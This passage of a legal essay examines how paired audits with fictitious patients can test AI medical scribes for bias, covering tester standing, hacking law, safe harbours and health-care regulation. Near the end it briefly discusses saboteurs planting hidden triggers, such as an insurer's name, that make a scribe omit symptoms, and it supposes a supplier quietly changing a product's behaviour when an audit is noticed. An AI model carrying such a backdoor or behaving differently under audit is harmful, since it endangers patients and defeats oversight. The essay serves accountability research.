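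Someone testing software could answer part of this objection. A model without memory has no record of a returning tester, and repeated runs give an estimate of how likely it is to treat the next tester unequally. The tester would still need a plan to return and an injury that the law recognises.

The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services, Inc.* (2000) was more favourable to testers. In 1995 the Legal Assistance Foundation of Chicago tested a security company advertising for a receptionist. It first sent the company two résumés, one from an applicant identifiable as white and one from an applicant identifiable as Black, whose credentials were comparable or better. The company phoned the white applicant three times but never contacted the Black applicant.

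The foundation then sent two Black testers, Kyra Kyles and Lolita Pierce, each paired with a white tester. Both white testers received job offers and declined them. When Kyles called afterwards, the company told her it had not yet chosen candidates for second interviews, and she heard nothing more. Pierce called around the time of the second offer, and the company told her the process was running late.

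The appeals court agreed with the D.C. Circuit about Section 1981 but allowed the Title VII claim. Title VII forbids an employer to classify applicants by race in ways that would "tend to deprive any individual" of opportunities. The court concluded that such treatment injures an applicant whether or not she wants the job. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had taken the same view in 1996 guidance and extended it to organisations that send testers.

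Two details of *Kyles* are useful to anyone designing an audit. The testers had signed over any damages to the foundation, and later to two other legal organisations, so that nobody could accuse them of inventing discrimination for money. The company had filed a counterclaim for fraud because the testers had lied about wanting the job. The trial judge gave up jurisdiction over the counterclaim when she dismissed their suit, so she did not decide whether the lie was fraudulent.

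### Later limits on who can sue

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff has standing to sue a company for breaking a statute only if the violation caused the plaintiff concrete harm. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. For 1,853 of them, it had sent reports containing the flag to businesses, and those people could sue over the error. The other 6,332 could not, because the company had not sent the false information about them to anyone.

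This reasoning is a problem for AI audits. If an AI scribe omits a symptom from a note about an invented patient and only the auditor reads the note, the note resembles the credit files that TransUnion never sent.

Two years later the Court had a chance to reconsider directly whether testers can sue. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites did not say whether they had accessible rooms, although she had no plans to stay in them. Federal appeals courts had split three to three on whether she could sue. The U.S. Supreme Court left the disagreement unresolved in *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023) because Laufer had dropped her cases after another court disciplined one of her lawyers.

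Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Laufer had no standing. He distinguished *Havens* by arguing that the housing law gives people a right to truthful information, while the Americans with Disabilities Act only prohibits discrimination. Havens Realty had also lied to Coleman personally, whereas Laufer had searched for websites with missing information. His opinion does not bind other courts, but defendants can use it to argue against testers who rely on statutes without an express right to information.

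The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) then limited the other part of *Havens*, the right of organisations to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, medical associations challenged the government's looser rules for an abortion drug. They claimed standing because they had spent money on studies and advocacy in response. The Court replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It called *Havens* "an unusual case" and explained that HOME could sue because false information interfered directly with its counselling service. It compared HOME to a shop whose supplier had sold it defective goods.

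Lower courts have had to apply the 2024 ruling to housing groups. In 2025, the Sixth Circuit sent *Fair Hous. Ctr. of Metro. Detroit v. Am. House Grosse Pointe* back for a new look at standing. Before the 2024 ruling, the trial court in a similar case brought by the same group had found standing because the group had diverted resources to oppose the defendants' conduct.

An organisation that audits scribes would therefore have a weak claim if its only loss were the cost of the audit. A hospital that bought the scribe is much closer to the shop in the Court's comparison, because it paid for the product and relies on it to treat patients.

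### Could a fictitious patient sue?

The plaintiff would have to be a real person, such as an actor who visits a clinic and plays the patient, because a script cannot sue. Suppose the clinic's scribe omits weight loss more often from women's notes than from men's, and the actor is a woman whose note leaves it out. She might rely on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money.

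She would have to persuade a court that the unequal note injured her. The reasoning in *Kyles* helps, since it counts discrimination as an injury even when the tester does not want the job. Thomas's reasoning counts against her, because Section 1557 prohibits discrimination without expressly granting a right to an accurate note. She was also never ill, so the omission could not have delayed her treatment.

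Damages would be another obstacle. Kyles and Pierce sought damages for humiliation, but in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress in private suits under the Affordable Care Act. The actor could ask for an order against future discrimination, but she would face the same difficulty as the students in Washington.

Many audits would not produce even this limited legal claim. No patient has spoken to anyone when the voices are synthetic, and the same actor plays both members of the pair when recordings are spliced.

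A real patient would make a better plaintiff than a tester, as Coles did, and the audit could supply the evidence. The patient has no second note to compare with the original, but if the clinic has kept the recording, an expert could run it through the scribe hundreds of times, then do the same with only the patient's sex changed. This would not be possible with a landlord, who cannot repeat the same conversation with a different applicant. The expert would need the version of the scribe that wrote the original note, so the patient's lawyers should ask the supplier to preserve it.

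### False profiles and the fear of prosecution

Testers also need to know whether the test is lawful. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race, sex or age. They planned to post fictitious jobs, create fictitious job seekers and compare the rankings. The sites they named included LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor, whose terms of service prohibited false information or fake accounts.

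The researchers were worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms define authorised access, anyone who breaks them by lying in a profile could be committing a crime. In 2016 Wilson, Mislove and others asked a court to rule that applying the law to such research would violate their freedom of speech.

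The government argued that the researchers had no real reason to fear prosecution. But it had used this provision in similar cases before and would not promise to refrain from prosecuting them. A senior Justice Department official testified that a prosecution on such facts was not "impossible", although he did not expect one. Mislove said he worried about exposing his students to the risk.

In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the plan would not be a crime. He reasoned that the CFAA treats unauthorised access as a kind of trespass, so access is unauthorised only if a person gets past a barrier that checks who is allowed in, such as a password. Terms of service are not such a barrier. They are often long, hard to find and subject to change, so they give poor warning of what is criminal. Making it a crime to break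 them would also let website owners write their own criminal law. Because the research was lawful under this reading, Bates dismissed the case without deciding the free-speech question.

The ruling left several situations open:

- **False credentials.** The researchers planned to log in with passwords from accounts they had created and to pay any fees. Wilson had previously used a real company's details to get into one site, and Bates did not decide whether that would be a crime. An auditor who gave a false medical licence number to open an account with a scribe would face the same uncertainty.
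- **Explicit warnings.** Bates did not decide whether a letter telling a researcher to stay away would make later visits to a public website unauthorised. An auditor who receives one should get legal advice before sending more pairs.
- **Private systems.** The ruling concerned consumer websites that anyone could join. It gives no permission to use a hospital employee's login or to enter a system that the auditor has no right to use.

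The researchers also intended to state in each profile that the person or job was not real, so that no applicant or employer would waste time on it. But a language model that reads this label might treat the profile differently. An auditor who leaves out the label needs another way to protect real users, such as testing in an account that nobody else can see.

### How Van Buren bears on AI audits

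The Supreme Court interpreted the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He had a valid login but broke a rule against using the database for private purposes. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because a person does that only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

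This supports the result in *Sandvig*. The majority noted that the government's broader reading could criminalize embellishing an online dating profile. An auditor who pays for an AI scribe and feeds it fictitious consultations obtains only notes that any customer could obtain, whatever the purpose of the test.

However, the Court said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can put information off limits. The *Sandvig* court answered that question, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against bringing CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites would not by itself justify a charge. It can change this policy, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their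 own computer-crime laws.

### Breach of contract and account bans

An auditor who is safe from prosecution may still be breaking a contract. Bates noted that violating terms of service could have consequences under civil law. A company that sued would normally have to prove its losses to recover more than a token sum, and it might lose nothing from a few hundred fictitious consultations paid for at the ordinary price. But a legal defence is expensive even when the claim is weak. Some contracts also forbid customers to publish test results, so publishing the report could be riskier than running the test.

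A ban is the more immediate threat, because the supplier can impose one without going to court. If the supplier closes the account after half the runs, the auditor may have too few pairs to detect the effect. The supplier could also notice the audit and quietly change how it handles that account, so that the results no longer describe the product other customers use.

In March 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research and not to suspend the accounts used for it. They called these promises safe harbours. The second promise matters because a company that gave up its right to sue could still shut the researcher out. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise of this kind for AI systems. Such a promise protects researchers only if the company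 they are testing has adopted it.

Researchers asked for an exemption from the ban on bypassing technical locks in US copyright law so that they could study bias and other faults in AI models. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, largely because the obstacles they described, such as account bans, did not come from that law.

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by negotiating permission to test before it buys a scribe. The contract should allow fictitious patients, state how many test runs the hospital may make, and protect the hospital's account and its right to report the results to regulators. It should not require the hospital to announce each test in advance, because the supplier could then treat the test recordings differently.

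### What a pair proves in court

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than another without sufficient justification. If an AI scribe writes a shorter note because the patient is a woman, that is disparate treatment. If it makes more mistakes in noisy rooms, and clinics that serve mostly Black patients are noisier, that could be disparate impact.

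A paired audit is evidence of different treatment because only the attribute changes. Gurian (2013) describes housing tests as a source of "rock-solid evidence" that can separate a prohibited reason for a refusal from a legitimate one. That description is plausible when a landlord tells two people opposite things about the same apartment, but too strong for a single pair of notes from a scribe, since the notes may differ by chance.

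An employment suit may begin with little statistical evidence. In *Kyles*, the résumés and the two pairs of visits gave three comparisons, and all three favoured the white applicant. If the company had been equally likely to favour either member of a pair, this would have happened one time in eight. The testers also had other evidence, such as the company's statement that it had not chosen candidates when it had already offered someone the job. The appeals court took the testers' account as true and decided only whether they could sue, not whether the evidence proved discrimination.

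Kline and colleagues, whose study of 108 employers identified 23 as likely to discriminate, doubt whether statistical results from an audit would be enough on their own to win a Title VII case. They think such results could help build a case or direct an investigation towards better evidence. They add that an employer could use an audit that found no sign of discrimination in its defence, although it would probably need further evidence too.

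A court can infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment, so a plaintiff does not need a confession. This inference is harder when the difference comes from an association the AI scribe learned, because the hospital did not choose it and the supplier may not have known about it. If the hospital keeps using the scribe unchanged after an audit has revealed the gap, it will find it harder to call the unequal notes an accident.

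An individual patient faces a further problem. Even if women's notes omit a symptom more often, the omission from one woman's note might have happened anyway. Let p₁ be the omission rate for women and p₀ the rate for otherwise identical men. The share of women's omissions that would not have occurred for a man is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the omission rates are 15% for women and 10% for men, sex caused at least one third of the women's omissions. If the rates are 30% and 10%, it caused at least two thirds. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the 30% rate could support a patient's claim that her sex caused the omission, while the 15% rate would leave it in doubt. If the women's rate is less than double the men's, a patient would need other evidence, even if the audit measured both rates exactly.

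Regulators can act without an injured patient or tester. According to Kline and colleagues, the EEOC can file a charge itself when nobody has come forward, and it filed an average of 13 a year from 2016 to 2019. It also opened an average of 138 investigations a year into age discrimination and unequal pay on its own initiative. An auditor who cannot sue can still give the results to an agency, although the agency may choose not to act.

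### Federal policy on unequal effects

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. In December the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed removing its own disparate impact regulations. None of this repealed the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue employers on that basis.

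The change does not affect the most direct kind of paired evidence. If an audit varies a patient's race and the note gets worse, that is evidence of different treatment, which remains unlawful.

The policy matters more when the audit varies something that is only associated with a protected group. Suppose a scribe omits more symptoms for patients on Medicaid. The pairs would show different treatment by insurer, which federal discrimination law does not generally prohibit. If Medicaid patients in the area were more likely to be Black, a lawyer could argue that the scribe had an unequal effect by race. That argument would need data on the clinic's real patients as well as the pairs, and federal agencies have been told not to pursue arguments of this kind.

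A scribe that performs badly with a Nigerian accent might be responding to the speaker's apparent origin, which looks like different treatment, or it might recognise those sounds less well, which looks like a neutral limitation with unequal effects. Scoring the transcript separately from the note would help distinguish the two.

### Health care rules in the United States and Europe

A 2024 regulation that implements Section 1557 gives American hospitals a more specific duty. Under 45 CFR 92.210, they must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These last two duties took effect in May 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi vacated the regulation's extension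 of sex discrimination to gender identity, but did not remove the general duty to check such tools.

It is unclear whether the rule covers scribes. The rule defines a decision support tool broadly, as any technology that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. But the health department said it did not mean to cover tools for administrative work such as billing, medical coding or scheduling. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or tests probably meets the definition. A supplier could argue that a scribe that only drafts notes does administrative work, although the next doctor will use those notes to decide on treatment.

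The duty to look for certain inputs is also poorly suited to a scribe. A risk calculator may have a box for the patient's race, which a hospital can find by reading the manual. A scribe may have no such box, yet the audio it processes can reveal the patient's sex, age and accent. A paired audit would be a sensible way to make a "reasonable effort", but the rule does not require one. Whether or not the rule applies, Section 1557 itself prohibits the hospital from discriminating.

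The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on suppliers. Suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk must examine the training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must protect the system against poisoned training data and similar attacks. The duty to protect against attacks could cover a trigger planted on any attribute, including those that discrimination law doesn't protect.

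The high-risk class includes hiring software, emergency triage systems and many medical devices. A scribe that only transcribes and summarises may fall outside it, while one that recommends treatment could count as a medical device. When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

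### Triggers that discrimination law does not cover

A saboteur has no reason to choose a legally protected attribute. If an AI scribe leaves out symptoms when a patient names company B as the insurer, an audit could prove the dependence beyond reasonable doubt without showing any unlawful discrimination. The same is true of a trigger based on the patient's employer. No general federal law protects political views against discrimination by private companies, but some places offer some protection. The District of Columbia, for example, bans discrimination by party affiliation in employment, housing and public services.

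Other areas of law may apply, and each requires something different in addition to the pairs.

| Legal route | Who could use it | What they would need besides the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The hospital | A promise that the scribe's behaviour broke |
| Consumer protection | A regulator, or in some states a buyer | A misleading claim about the product, or serious harm that buyers could not avoid |
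| Fraud or kickbacks | Prosecutors, and sometimes a whistleblower | Proof of knowledge, deception or payment |
| Computer crime | Prosecutors | Proof that someone intentionally damaged the system without permission |

The government could use fraud law against Practice Fusion because investigators found the payment behind its pain alert. Computer-crime law could apply to an employee who planted a trigger without the supplier's knowledge. The CFAA, which Wilson and Mislove worried about, also prohibits sending code to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data. Prosecutors would have to identify the employee and prove intent.

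Paired evidence is best suited to contract claims, because a hospital usually does not have to prove why the supplier broke a promise. But a general promise of "accurate notes" might not help, since every scribe makes some mistakes, so the supplier could call the missing symptoms ordinary errors. The hospital should ask for a promise about differences, such as a guarantee that the omission rate for a list of key symptoms will not differ by more than 2 percentage points when only the insurer, employer or another non-clinical fact changes.

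The contract also needs to specify how the two sides will measure the gap and what happens if the result is unclear. Showing that a gap is below 2 points can take thousands of pairs. A supplier that has to prove it meets the limit must pay for those pairs or accept that it has not passed. If the hospital has to prove a breach instead, the scribe would stay in use after a small, inconclusive audit.
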